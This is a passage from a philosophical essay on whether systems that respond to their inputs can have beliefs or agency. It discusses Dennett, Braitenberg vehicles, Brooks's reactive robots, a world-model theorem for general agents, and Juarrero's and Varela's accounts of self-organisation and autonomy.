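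Dennett later held that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. The claim needs a limit, because the method seems to work for everything. We could correctly predict that a lectern will stay where it is by saying that it believes it is in the best place in the world and wants to stay there. Dennett replied that this doesn't let us predict anything about the lectern that we couldn't predict already.

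In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett treated the thermostat as a borderline case. We can say that it believes the room is too cold and wants it to be warmer, and predict that it will turn on the heater. Dennett was willing to count it among the simplest systems with beliefs, but said that it is hardly clear what its beliefs are about. If someone connected the same control box to a float and a valve, it would regulate the water in a tank instead, without any change inside the box.

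Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat. It might have several ways of detecting the temperature, including a camera that can recognise shivering people, and several ways of raising it, such as ordering more fuel. It might have enough information about geography to infer that a house in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. This device would be difficult to connect to a water tank without rebuilding it, because so much of its organisation is specific to heating a house. As its connections to the world increase, fewer interpretations of its internal states fit. Dennett thought there was no particular point at which the device would start to have real beliefs.

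In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett has some sympathy with this but still objects to taking the intentional stance towards an ordinary thermostat. A single mechanism explains all the behaviour we might explain by its beliefs and goals, so mentioning them adds nothing. A cat that wants to get into the kitchen, by contrast, may scratch at the door, climb through a window or wait for someone to come home. These actions involve different muscles and triggers, and the cat's goal explains what the actions have in common.

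This gives a good reason not to credit the thermostat with beliefs, and it doesn't depend on whether the thermostat responds only to prior inputs. The cat may be just as much a product of its constitution and past. For Dennett, the argument's first premise is irrelevant to its conclusion unless the system, like a doorbell, has so few ways of responding that the intentional stance is pointless.

Many critics objected that this turns beliefs into useful fictions. Sailors can navigate by treating the stars as points on a rotating sphere, even though no such sphere exists. Perhaps the chess computer has no beliefs either, and we only find it convenient to talk as if it did.

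In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett replied that the predictions succeed because of something real. He proposed that data contain a pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing every item. For example, a row of 10,000 dots might alternate between black and white except at three places. We could list every dot, or write "alternate, starting with black, but change numbers 17, 402 and 8,110". The shorter description works because of how the dots are arranged, and it would work even if nobody had thought of it.

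Attributing beliefs can save far more effort. If a friend phones to say she'll be at your house by six with two bottles of wine, you can predict roughly where she and the wine will be that evening. A physicist would have to track an enormous number of particles to make the same prediction, and would miss why different movements could have the same result. If the friend's car broke down, she would probably take a bus and still bring the wine, because she intends to get there with it.

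This seems a good reply to the charge of mere fiction, but it raises other problems. Dennett accepted that two people might interpret the same creature differently, with equal success overall but different mistakes, and that there might then be no fact about which of them was right. Someone who thinks there must be a fact about what they believe will find this hard to accept. Stich objected that the method also deals badly with irrational beliefs, since it starts from what a system ought to believe. Block's list is a further problem because the intentional stance would predict its remarks as well as it predicts Aunt Bertha's, which suggests that the two have the same beliefs.

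Dennett also denied any deep difference between the thermostat's borrowed meaning and the bird's own. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), he described a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a state he called Q, which releases a drink. If a metal disc puts it into Q, the machine has made a mistake. Then somebody takes the machine to Panama, where its new owners use it because quarter-balboa coins also trigger Q. Q now means that a quarter-balboa has gone in, and an American quarter causes the mistake, though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thought that people are in the same position, with natural selection in place of the owners, and that looking inside them wouldn't reveal any deeper fact about what their states mean. Dretske could reply that a bird changes its own connections after a bad meal, whereas the drinks machine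 learns nothing when it moves to Panama.

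## Robots that only react to what they sense (1984 to 1995)

While philosophers debated what gives an internal state its meaning, a few researchers asked how much a machine could do with hardly any internal state. In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described fourteen kinds of imaginary machine, starting with very simple ones. One of these has a light sensor and a motorized wheel on each side. More light on a sensor makes the connected motor run faster. The builder can connect each sensor to the motor on the same side or the opposite side.

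Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so the left sensor reads 8 and the right sensor reads 5. Each reading sets the speed of one wheel in centimetres per second.

| Wiring | Left wheel | Right wheel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 8 | 5 | turns right, away from the lamp |
| Crossed | 5 | 8 | turns left, towards the lamp |

If the wheels are 10 centimetres apart, the difference of 3 centimetres per second turns the vehicle at 0.3 radians, or about 17 degrees, per second. The vehicle with straight wiring slows down as it gets further from the light, and Braitenberg called it a coward. He called the one with crossed wiring aggressive, since it turns until the lamp is straight ahead, then speeds up and hits it. He also considered wiring in which light slows the motors, and used the word "love" for the version in which each sensor slows the wheel on its own side. If each wheel's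 speed is 10 minus the reading from that side, the speeds in the example are 2 and 5, and the vehicle turns towards the lamp but slows down as it approaches.

None of these vehicles has a memory, because the two sensor readings at any moment alone determine the two motor speeds. Their paths can still be complicated, since each movement changes the next readings. *Braitenberg Vehicles explore Reality*, which describes a physical version, stresses that a system's interaction with its environment often matters more for understanding it than the system itself.

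The word "aggressive" helps someone who has never seen the wiring to predict that the vehicle will chase a moving lamp. But someone who knows the wiring can predict this more exactly, and can also predict correctly where the word misleads. If somebody switches off the lamp in a dark room, the vehicle stops, whereas an aggressive dog might search for a rival that had gone behind a shed. Similarly, a "coward" pointing exactly at a lamp drives straight into it, because both its readings are equal. Bennett's objection to attributing beliefs to a thermostat applies here too, since one simple mechanism explains everything the word was supposed to explain.

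### Brooks's layers

Rodney Brooks began building mobile robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in late 1984. Earlier robots, such as Shakey from the late 1960s, used their sensors to build a model of their surroundings, used the model to plan their actions, and carried out the plan. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) recalls that these earlier robots were extremely slow and worked in places where almost nothing moved. In some of Shakey's tests, a "gremlin" secretly moved a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours.

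Brooks instead let the robot keep consulting its sensors. His slogan was "The world is its own best model." A robot avoiding a chair can detect where the chair is now, so it doesn't need a record that will be wrong as soon as somebody moves the chair.

He built the control system in layers. Each layer is a small network that produces one kind of behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles, and all the layers run at the same time. They can send conflicting commands to the motors, so the designer adds connections that let one signal block or replace another. *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991) describes a module for stopping short, which overrides the other signals when something looms in front of the robot. The designer builds these priorities into the wiring, so no central program compares the options.

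Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen, used sonar to keep away from people and furniture. A higher layer chose a place and steered the robot toward it, while the lower layer avoided obstacles. The second robot, Herbert, wandered around looking for soda cans to pick up and bring back to its starting point. It picked up cans more than a hundred times and completed the whole task once.

Herbert kept no internal state for longer than three seconds, and its behaviour modules did not send messages to one another. After the laser system had lined the robot up with a can, the arm started to reach when its modules detected that the wheels had stopped turning. The fingers closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between them, so a person could hand Herbert a can and it would retract its arm as usual.

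Herbert used rules to get home, such as turning left after going south through a doorway. It followed one set of rules when its hand was empty and another when it was holding a can, so its hand served as a memory. Herbert's circuits contained no record of what had happened a minute earlier, but a can it had picked up then could still change which way it turned.

Even a system with almost no memory can sometimes change its surroundings so that a later input carries information an earlier one lacked. This matters because the argument rests on an unstated assumption that a system has no other way to get what a single input doesn't carry. A doorbell can't change its later inputs, because ringing doesn't affect the next press.

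### How much the robots remembered

Brooks objected to central models made of symbols that a program manipulates, and to explicit representations of goals. His critics thought he opposed all internal representations, but he rejected the criticism and said that his systems "can certainly have state".

Maja Mataric built a robot called Toto in the same laboratory. As Toto followed walls and furniture around an office, it assigned a piece of circuitry to each landmark it detected and linked the pieces for neighbouring landmarks. To send Toto to a landmark, a higher layer activated the piece for that landmark. The activation spread along the links, adding up distances, and when it reached the piece for Toto's current location, it indicated which way to go next. Toto could therefore head for a place that its sensors couldn't detect. Brooks thought this showed that such robots can have expectations,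 plans and goals.

Another robot, with six legs, learnt to walk. Each leg adjusted the timing of its movements based on what the other legs were doing and whether a switch on the belly detected that the robot had sagged to the floor. The robot had a steady gait after about twenty trials per leg, which took a minute or two. Both this robot and Toto had memory, so Brooks's results support a weaker claim than his slogan. They show that a robot can do without a complete central model and can sometimes manage with very little memory.

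On meaning, Brooks held that an agent has only "random symbols" unless it continually perceives and takes part in the world, and that physical contact with the world stops the regress of rules for applying rules. His view resembles the robot reply to Searle, and Searle's answer to that reply would also apply to Herbert. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, questions the need for a body, arguing that researchers can study complete agents in real software environments such as operating systems and databases.

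Dreyfus objected that these robots respond only to fixed features of their surroundings and not to changing significance. He seems right about Herbert's hand, which closed on anything that broke the beam. The regress stopped there because the designer had fixed what a broken beam would mean.

### The bee chasing me

Philip Agre and David Chapman tried to build significance into what a program perceives. Their program Pengi (1987) played a video game in which bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks, and the penguin can kill them by kicking blocks at them. A conventional program might give each bee a name, such as Bee-27, and track its location. Pengi instead used representations such as "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me-now". Agre and Chapman called these *deictic*, meaning that what they refer to depends on the agent's own position and activity, as with "here" and "my left".

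The advantage is that one rule covers every bee. With 10 bees and 50 blocks, there are 500 possible pairs of bee and block, but Pengi needs only a rule about the bee chasing it and the block between them. Brooks explains that the bee may or may not be the one that was chasing the penguin two minutes ago, and that this makes no difference for the task.

Pengi's representation includes the bee's importance to the penguin, somewhat as Dreyfus's city dweller sees a corner as the way home. But Agre and Chapman chose the roles that Pengi could represent. In a game where one particular bee was harmless, "the bee chasing me" would not distinguish that bee from the others, so Pengi would need some way to recognise it again.

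### When the situation isn't enough

Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, thought this approach could explain a great deal of behaviour. He called an activity *situation-determined* when what the agent can perceive determines what it should do. His example is a jigsaw puzzle. The shape of a gap determines whether a piece fits, and a correct placement never spoils a later one, so the player needn't think ahead. If two pieces look equally likely, trying one usually shows whether it fits.

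Reaction is unreliable when the right action depends on something that the agent can't perceive. Kirsh lists five kinds of activity that cause trouble:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one may have to predict
- responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, including future dangers
- using a recipe or advice that somebody has stated from no particular point of view
- solving a problem in advance, such as how many sheets of paper a parcel will need
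- creative activity that no stimulus controls, including much of language

Making tea involves both sorts of control. A person can pour and stir by watching the cup, but how many cups she should bring depends on how many people are waiting in another room, and how she should arrange the tray depends partly on the route she will take. Kirsh also imagines being told that a friend has broken his legs in a car accident. You now expect to see him on crutches, and may recognise him from a distance because of them.

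Kirsh concluded that agents need concepts, which let them recognise the same thing in different circumstances and combine what they know about it in new ways. A person with the concept of a dog can work out that hitting one would hurt it, even though its capacity for pain isn't visible. Kirsh accepted that a simple machine with internal states can encode a simple future. He doubted that it could cope with a future that branches in many ways, because the same present could then lead to outcomes that call for different actions.

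It isn't clear that all five of Kirsh's activities require concepts in his sense. Mataric's robot Toto used a map of linked circuits to respond to places beyond the range of its sensors, though Kirsh revised his article in January 1988, before she published that work. His examples are better evidence that the activities need some internal state about absent things than that this state must take a particular form.

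In a footnote, Kirsh considers defining "situation-determined" more broadly, so that the situation and the agent's inner state together determine what it does. He rejects this definition because agents are usually determined in that way, so the term would just mean "determined". Suppose a woman brings six cups because she remembers inviting five friends. What she sees in the kitchen doesn't determine the number of cups, but it may do so together with what she remembers. Kirsh's objection to reactive robots depends on whether an action requires reasoning, not on whether the robot is determined. His objection also doesn't exactly match the memoryless reading, because he allows that a jigsaw player's inner state affects where she looks.

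Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings drew a related contrast in "Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice" (1995). A *reactive* agent perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes in it. A *proactive* agent also takes the initiative to pursue its goals, rather than only responding to its environment. They wanted an agent to be both. A delivery robot, for example, should swerve to avoid a child, but also leave for the post room at three o'clock without waiting for someone to prompt it.

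A system that only responds to prior inputs can still be proactive in this sense. The delivery robot leaves at three because somebody told it to that morning and its clock has been running since. Nothing in the corridor triggers the departure, but the robot's history can still determine it completely.

### What agents with distant goals must have learnt

Brooks's slogan raised the question of whether an agent could become good at many different tasks without learning how its environment works. Decades later, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain assumptions, it could not.

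Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean an approximation of the environment's *transition probabilities*, the chances of each possible next state given the present state and an action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term for video generators, learned simulators and other kinds of model.

The assumptions are that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe the present state completely, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent must also have at least two actions and be able to get from any state to any other. The agent is a *policy*, a fixed rule that takes a goal and the history so far and gives an action, so it is history-determined by definition. A goal can be a sequence of steps or a set of alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to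 repair a machine through a series of operations or to find an engineer.

Two numbers describe how capable the agent is. The depth *n* is the largest number of steps in the goals it can handle. The failure rate δ says how far it may fall short of the best possible agent, so that its chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If *p* is a transition probability, the policy alone determines an estimate of *p* whose error is at most

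√[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

If an agent is only half as successful as the best possible one (δ = 0.5) and *p* is 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for goals of 101 steps and at most 0.01 for goals of 10,001 steps. Even a mediocre agent must therefore have an accurate model if it can pursue very long goals. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If *p* is 0.001, the limit for 101 steps is about 0.006, six times the probability.

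The proof extracts the model by offering the agent either-or goals and observing its choices. As a simplified example, suppose an observer wants to know how often a robot's push opens a sticky door that closes again by itself. She gives the robot ten pushes and has it indicate by its first move whether its goal is to open the door at most *k* times or more than *k* times. If each push works with probability 0.7, the chance of at most six openings is about 0.35, so a perfect agent chooses "more than six". The chance of at most seven is about 0.62, so it chooses "at most seven". From this switch between *k* = 6 and *k* = 7, the observer can estimate that the probability is near 0.7 without touching the door or looking inside the robot.

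Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's competence assumption. The recovered models still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learnt to handle longer goals.

This helps explain why Brooks's approach worked as well as it did, and what its limits are. Agents in the theorem can see everything about the present state, so they never need a stored picture of where things are. But they still need to have learnt what their actions would lead to, because looking at the world doesn't reveal what would happen after a series of actions they haven't taken. These outcomes are the merely possible things that Kirsh thought a reactive creature would miss.

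The result doesn't cover short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove separately that if an agent cares only about the state immediately after its first action, even a perfect policy sets no useful limits on the transition probabilities. Such an agent chooses the action more likely to open the door, whether the two actions' chances are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.3 and 0.1. It needs to rank its actions, but not to know how likely each is to work. A short-sighted agent might still have a world model, but its success doesn't show that it does. The same is largely true of Braitenberg's vehicles.

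The first proof also does not cover agents that, like every real robot, can observe only part of their surroundings. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), claims to extend the theorem to them. Other researchers already cite the original theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, as in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026).

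The theorem's implications for understanding are less clear. Richens and colleagues state that it proves a model exists in the policy, but not that the agent uses the model to plan, and that it supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows. A gigantic table listing a good action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem, because an observer could recover the transition probabilities from its entries. Like Block's list of conversations, the table might only look up the right entry and output it.

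The theorem also doesn't determine what the agent's states are about. An observer who recovers the model from the robot's choices learns the probabilities of moving from one state to another, but she already knew which state was the open door. The same policy would do equally well in a computer game whose states and actions had the same probabilities, so an observer couldn't tell from the policy alone whether it concerned a door or a picture of one.

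## Self-organisation as the source of meaning and action (1979 to 2025)

An observer can interpret a robot's policy as being about a door only if she already knows which of its states is the open door. The Chilean biologist Francisco Varela thought that describing any system by its inputs and outputs similarly depends on the observer. The observer decides what counts as an input or a correct output, so the meanings come from outside the system. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), Varela called this way of treating a system *control*, or external law. He contrasted it with *autonomy*, or self-law, in which a system's own processes keep producing the organisation that makes it the system it is.

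A smoke alarm goes off for burnt toast as well as burning curtains. The toast is a false alarm only because the people who bought the device care about fires, much as the drinks machine's mistakes depended on its owners. A living cell, by contrast, maintains itself. Its enzymes build its membrane, the membrane keeps the enzymes together, and both break down if the cell runs out of energy. More sugar is therefore better than less for a starving cell, regardless of what any observer cares about. Autonomy in this sense means self-maintenance, not running unattended, which a smoke alarm does for years.

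Varela's distinction allows a new version of the argument against input-driven systems:

1. An input matters to a system only if some outcomes are better or worse for that system.
2. Outcomes are better or worse for a system only if it has to keep itself in existence.
3. A machine that people define by its inputs and outputs doesn't have to do this.
4. So nothing that reaches such a machine matters to it, and it has no aims of its own to act on.

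This is a reconstruction from several writers, but it avoids the main fault of the older argument. Giving the machine a memory doesn't get around this argument, because none of the premises is about how much of the past a system retains. The premises also don't rule out people, because people have to eat and breathe. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is much less obvious than the others.

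### Causes that stop too soon

Juarrero arrived at a similar position through the philosophy of action. When a cue strikes a billiard ball, the cue's influence ends as the ball starts to roll. Juarrero thinks that modern philosophers took collisions like this as the model for all causes, including intentions. They had also inherited Aristotle's principle that nothing moves itself, so they looked for a cause of action that was separate from the action. But someone carrying a full cup of tea across a room has to control the movement all the way. Juarrero concludes that an intention has to persist through the act and direct it, rather than only start the movement.

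Her evidence includes cases like the climber whose nerves loosened his grip. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man intends to kill his uncle for the inheritance. The thought agitates him so much that he drives too fast and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Davidson discussed a gunman whose shot misses his victim but stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Philosophers call these *deviant* (or wayward) causal chains. The intention causes the intended outcome, but by such a strange route that the person didn't bring it about intentionally.

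A theory that mentions only the intention and the outcome can't distinguish these deaths from ordinary murders. John Collier's 2002 review of *Dynamics in Action* describes this as a dilemma in which either acts of will play no essential part in what happens, or everything they cause counts as willed, including unintended outcomes.

Juarrero's solution uses two terms from information theory. Suppose a woman means to draw a closed circle. *Equivocation* is the part of her intention that fails to reach the paper, as when she leaves a gap. *Noise* is whatever reaches the paper without coming from her intention, such as a wobble caused by a passing lorry. For Juarrero, behaviour counts as action only if the intention's content reaches it intact. The nephew's plan contained nothing about a pedestrian on that road, so its content didn't steer the car towards him.

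This argument succeeds against the crudest causal theories, but a cause can guide a movement from start to finish without being a new kind of cause. A homing torpedo corrects its course until it hits its target, and each correction is an ordinary physical event. Many defenders of the standard theory of action already hold that intentions start, sustain and guide movements.

Continuous guidance doesn't remove every deviant case either. Christopher Peacocke discussed a neurophysiologist who reads another man's intentions from his brain and stimulates his nerves to produce exactly the movements the man intends. The content of the man's intentions still determines his movements, but it is doubtful whether he himself is acting.

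### From letters to intentions

Juarrero argues that an intention acts as a *constraint* rather than a push. A constraint is a relation that changes the probabilities of what a system's parts do.

In written English, for example, *e* makes up about 12 or 13 per cent of a text and *u* a little under 3 per cent, whereas each letter would make up about 3.8 per cent if all 26 were equally common. Juarrero calls whatever produces such unequal frequencies a *context-free* constraint, because it makes some letters likelier than others regardless of their neighbours. After a *q*, however, the probability of *u* rises from about 0.03 to nearly 1. This is a *context-sensitive* constraint, which makes one event depend on another. Someone who knows about the *q* can predict the *u*, even though the *q* exerts no physical force on it.

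Constraints of this second kind rule some things out and make others possible. The alphabet allows nearly 12 million five-letter sequences, and almost none are English words. But if every sequence were equally likely, with no letter depending on any other, there would be no words at all. Juarrero thinks living things became more complex in a similar way, as parts that came to depend on one another could do things together that none could do alone.

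In Brain Inspired's *BI 174 Alicia Juarrero* (2023), an interview, Juarrero says she now uses "context-independent" instead of "context-free" because people told her that nothing is really free of context. The objection was fair, since the letter *u* has a frequency of just under 3 per cent only in English. She also says that context-independent constraints, such as gravity, produce nothing more interesting than clumps unless they are combined with context-dependent ones.

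Feedback can then build a system's past into its structure. For example, the first few people to cross a field flatten some grass, perhaps while walking around a puddle. The flattened strip is easier to walk on, so more people use it and flatten it further. Years after the puddle has dried up, the path still bends around that spot. The path makes some routes across the field much more probable than others, without pushing anybody. Juarrero's own examples include chemical reactions whose products speed up their own production.

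She pictures a person's tendencies as a landscape, with valleys for what the person is likely to do and ridges for what they will probably avoid. Forming an intention reshapes the landscape. Once I decide to greet you, waving and saying "Hi!" become more likely and turning away becomes less likely. If a lorry then drowns out my voice, waving becomes even more likely. The same intention can therefore produce different movements as circumstances change, and it doesn't matter which nerve cells carry it out.

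Juarrero's *Context Changes Everything* (2023) applies the idea far beyond human action. Enabling constraints bring a coherent whole into existence, constitutive constraints hold it together, and these in turn govern how it behaves. *Context Matters, an Introduction* (Juarrero, 2024) argues that English-speaking philosophers neglected phenomenologists and existentialists because of a general rejection of interdependence. A book on the same theme, *Why Context Matters*, followed in 2025.

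Nothing in this account takes people outside the history-determined reading of "only responds to prior inputs". What a system will probably do next depends on its position in its landscape, and Juarrero says that this depends on its own past and its surroundings. She stresses that much human behaviour is unpredictable. Nobody could have foretold that Nora would leave her family in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, though by the end we understand why she does. But a fixed rule can also produce unpredictable behaviour. Take

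next *x* = 4*x*(1 − *x*)

The tenth value is about 0.04 when the sequence starts from 0.3 and about 0.62 when it starts from 0.301. Anyone who measured the starting value slightly wrong would soon be unable to predict the sequence. Juarrero holds that even an omniscient observer couldn't foresee some transformations. If so, chance must play a part in them, and the definition of a history-determined system already includes random draws. She has therefore proposed an answer to the question of which kind of history makes a system an agent.

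Her answer covers more systems than some defenders of the argument would like. She says that hurricanes, although they have no intentions, are goal-directed because they preserve their overall organisation at the expense of their parts. She also cites artificial neural networks as evidence that the organisation of a system's dynamics can embody meaning. One well-known network, which Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice described in 1991, learnt to connect written words with features of their meanings. When they damaged it, it sometimes confused words with similar meanings, as some people with brain injuries do. This suggests it had organised words partly by meaning. Varela could reply that Hinton and Shallice had chosen the features and decided what each one stood for.

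To distinguish people from hurricanes, Juarrero adds that the dynamics behind an action must involve consciousness and meaning. She speculates that both emerge from self-organisation, but the theory of constraints doesn't explain how. Collier found the basic idea promising but some of the details vague or unlikely.

### A bacterium that can fail

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, working in Varela's tradition, explained more exactly what a hurricane lacks. They set out three conditions that they considered necessary and jointly sufficient for minimal agency. A bacterium such as *E. coli* in water with a little sugar meets all three.

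A bacterium swims in short, fairly straight runs, separated by tumbles that point it in a new direction. Because its body is so small, it compares the sugar around it now with the sugar a few seconds ago, and tumbles less often if the level is rising. If it swims at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last two seconds when it happens to be heading towards the sugar and one second when it is heading away, each pair of runs takes it 40 micrometres forward and 20 back. It gradually approaches the sugar without knowing where the sugar is, or even that it is itself moving.

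*Individuality* is the condition that the system, rather than an observer, determines what belongs to it. Barandiaran and colleagues define this by a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other and enables at least one other. Each process would run down if isolated from the network. The bacterium's metabolism and membrane meet this condition. A pen, a lamp and a desk form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them.

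*Interactional asymmetry* requires the system to be a source of what happens between it and its surroundings. This is harder to define than it sounds. Energy won't do as a test, because a gliding bird is acting although the wind does most of the work. Statistics won't do either, since someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in almost the same way for nearly the whole descent. Barandiaran and colleagues instead write

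d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)
d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)
Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

where *S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of its environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical. The third says that the agent sometimes changes one of those conditions, *p*. The diver's legs change her from a body resting on rock to a body in free fall, and gravity does the rest. The bacterium changes how often it tumbles.

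They concede that the person building the model often decides whether something counts as a condition or as one more variable. This is awkward for a theory that was supposed to work without an observer's choices.

*Normativity* means that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity, but a bacterium that swims away from its food is failing at something it must do to survive. This is the strongest answer so far to the demand for a system that can fail by its own standard.

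The conditions come apart in other cases:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Meets its own norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gas in a container | no | no | no |
| cell undergoing passive osmosis that benefits it | yes | no | yes |
| person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no |
| kitten that its mother is warming | yes | no | yes |
| bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism | yes | yes | yes |

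The last row specifies swimming that depends on metabolism because not all bacterial swimming does. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food, and that mutants unable to digest a sugar still swim towards it. One can describe this as a failure by the bacterium's own standard, like that of the frog that starves on pellets. But a response that continues whether or not the cell gains anything looks more like a reflex, and Barandiaran and colleagues leave the status of reflexes open.

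### Whether an algorithm could find what matters

In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), the biologist Johannes Jaeger and colleagues drew on the same tradition to argue for a much stronger conclusion, that working out what is relevant isn't a computation.

Jaeger and colleagues distinguish small worlds from large ones. In a small world, such as a game of chess, somebody has already specified the possible situations, the permitted moves and what counts as winning. An algorithm needs a problem specified in this way before it can start. Organisms live in a large world, where most things don't matter, information is often missing or misleading, and nobody has said what the problem is. An organism must first turn its situation into a definite problem. An algorithm that did this would need a definite specification of that task too, and so on. Jaeger and colleagues think organisms can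 define their own problems because they have to keep making themselves, which gives them a reason to treat some things as important.

This is close to Dreyfus's regress, and a similar reply applies. A process can produce a definite problem without first solving another one. Natural selection gave *E. coli* its few types of receptor for chemicals in the water without any bacterium having to work out that sugar was worth detecting. Training can do the same for a machine, as it did for the one that learnt when to expect singing. Jaeger and colleagues can answer that engineers choose the training data and decide what counts as success, so the machine still operates in a small world that the engineers made.

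That answer has some force, but it concerns where a machine's standards come from and doesn't rule out a computation that finds what is relevant by those standards. The bacterium also may not do much framing of its own, since its genes largely determine what it can detect. The argument seems better suited to animals that can discover new uses for things, such as a crow that bends a wire into a hook. Even then, Jaeger and colleagues would have to show that no system following an algorithm could make the same discovery, and the fact that an organism has needs doesn't prove this.

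### Flies in a white room

If an animal is a source of activity, it should sometimes act without a present stimulus to trigger it. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, looked for such activity in fruit flies. They tethered each fly inside a cylinder lit evenly from behind and measured its attempts to turn left or right.

One group of flies saw only white, whichever way they tried to turn. A second group saw a wall with a single black stripe, which moved when the fly tried to turn. A third group saw an evenly patterned wall that moved in the same way. The experimenters recorded the time between each fly's sudden attempts to turn.

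Maye and colleagues used the term "robot-hypothesis" for the view that a brain converts input into output and any remaining variation is noise. The flies in the white cylinder had practically constant visual input, so under this hypothesis the timing of their turns should have looked random. The team compared that timing with several kinds of computer-generated randomness.

| Possible source of the timing | Result |
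|---|---|
| random events at a constant average rate | the flies' intervals were further from ideal randomness |
| random events at a randomly changing rate | the spread of intervals was similar, but their order mattered only in the flies |
| a chain of random processes, each driving the next | the best version had weaker long-range correlations than the flies |

The first comparison involved 52 series of intervals, including the computer's, and differences as large as those found would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. To test whether order mattered, the experimenters shuffled each fly's intervals, which kept their lengths but destroyed their sequence. The shuffled series rarely had the same structure as the original, so when a fly next turned depended partly on when it had turned before. Nonlinear models predicted the turns slightly better than linear ones, but none predicted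 them well.

This is evidence against the idea that a fly is a memoryless system with some noise added. The cat with the severed spinal cord had already shown that a nervous system can produce changing output from constant input, but the flies' turning was much less regular than the alternation of the cat's muscles. Maye and colleagues emphasise, however, that deterministic processes may produce the variability, as in the equation with 0.3 and 0.301. A tethered fly facing a white wall may also still get input from its own body, such as the feel of its wings beating, tiredness or hunger. Even if its turns are ordered, they may serve no purpose.

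Spontaneous turning may also be less important outside the cylinder. In *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila*, Censi, Straw and colleagues (2013) found that a single quantity, computed from what a free-flying fly sees, could explain 93 per cent of its decisions to turn. That leaves about 7 per cent for internal processes and chance. A fly may need its own source of activity mainly when it has little to respond to.

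### One bit of autonomy

Nils Bertschinger and colleagues tried to turn autonomy into a number in *Autonomy* (2008). Their basic measure is the information that a system's present state carries about its next state, once we know the history of its environment:

autonomy = *H*(next state | inputs) − *H*(next state | inputs and present state)

*H* is uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit before anyone looks, and none afterwards.

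Suppose a bedside lamp with one button is equally likely to start on or off, and a coin toss each minute decides whether someone presses the button. From a record of all the presses, we can work out how often the lamp has changed but not whether it is on, so one bit of uncertainty remains about its next state. If we also know its present state, we can work out the next one. This removes the remaining uncertainty, so the lamp scores one bit.

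| System | *H* given the inputs | *H* given the inputs and present state | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| doorbell | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lamp that goes on or off at random each minute | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| toggle lamp, starting state unknown | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| toggle lamp, starting state known | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The measure gives sensible results for the first two rows. The doorbell depends entirely on its input, and the random lamp is unpredictable but doesn't govern itself. The last two results are stranger because they differ even though they describe the same lamp. If we know that it left the factory switched off, we can work out its state from the presses alone and its measured autonomy disappears, so the score partly reflects what an observer doesn't know.

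*Autonomy* warns about *synergetic* interactions, in which the environment and the system together carry information that neither carries alone. The measure works well when there are no such interactions, but the lamp example has one. When the presses are random, knowing only the latest press or only the lamp's present state doesn't help us predict its next state. A coin lying untouched under a cloth is a simpler example without this complication. It also scores one bit, because we can predict its next side from its present side but not from anything in the environment.

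A different difficulty arises when a system controls its environment. For example, a machine that prints its state on a paper strip every minute scores zero, because the strip is part of the environment and anyone who knows the environment's history already knows the machine's state. Bertschinger and colleagues suggest ignoring the environment's history in such cases. If researchers know how the system and its environment interact, they can also use a "causal" version of the measure.

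In a second piece, *Autonomy* (2009), Bertschinger reported a close relationship between autonomy and memory, as one would expect from the examples of the lamp and the coin. An agent may well need states that its surroundings don't fix, but the score doesn't measure whether the system makes itself or can do better or worse. An early working paper on the measure by Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues raised the ambitious possibility that autonomy might help define life. The example of the coin under a cloth suggests that this would take much more than the basic measure.

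### Whether wholes act on their parts

Juarrero's account depends on organised wholes affecting what their parts do. The philosopher Mario Bunge had denied in 1979 that they could. He argued that a level of organisation is a set and therefore a concept, and that concepts can't control anything, so talk of higher levels controlling lower ones is only a figure of speech.

When a thin layer of liquid is heated enough from below, it forms a pattern of rolling hexagonal cells. A molecule that had been moving at random now tends to rise in the middle of a cell and sink at its edge. Juarrero says that the pattern constrains the molecule. She replies to Bunge that he assumes all causes work like collisions. The whole consists of its parts, so it doesn't strike them from outside, but their relations to one another change what each is likely to do.

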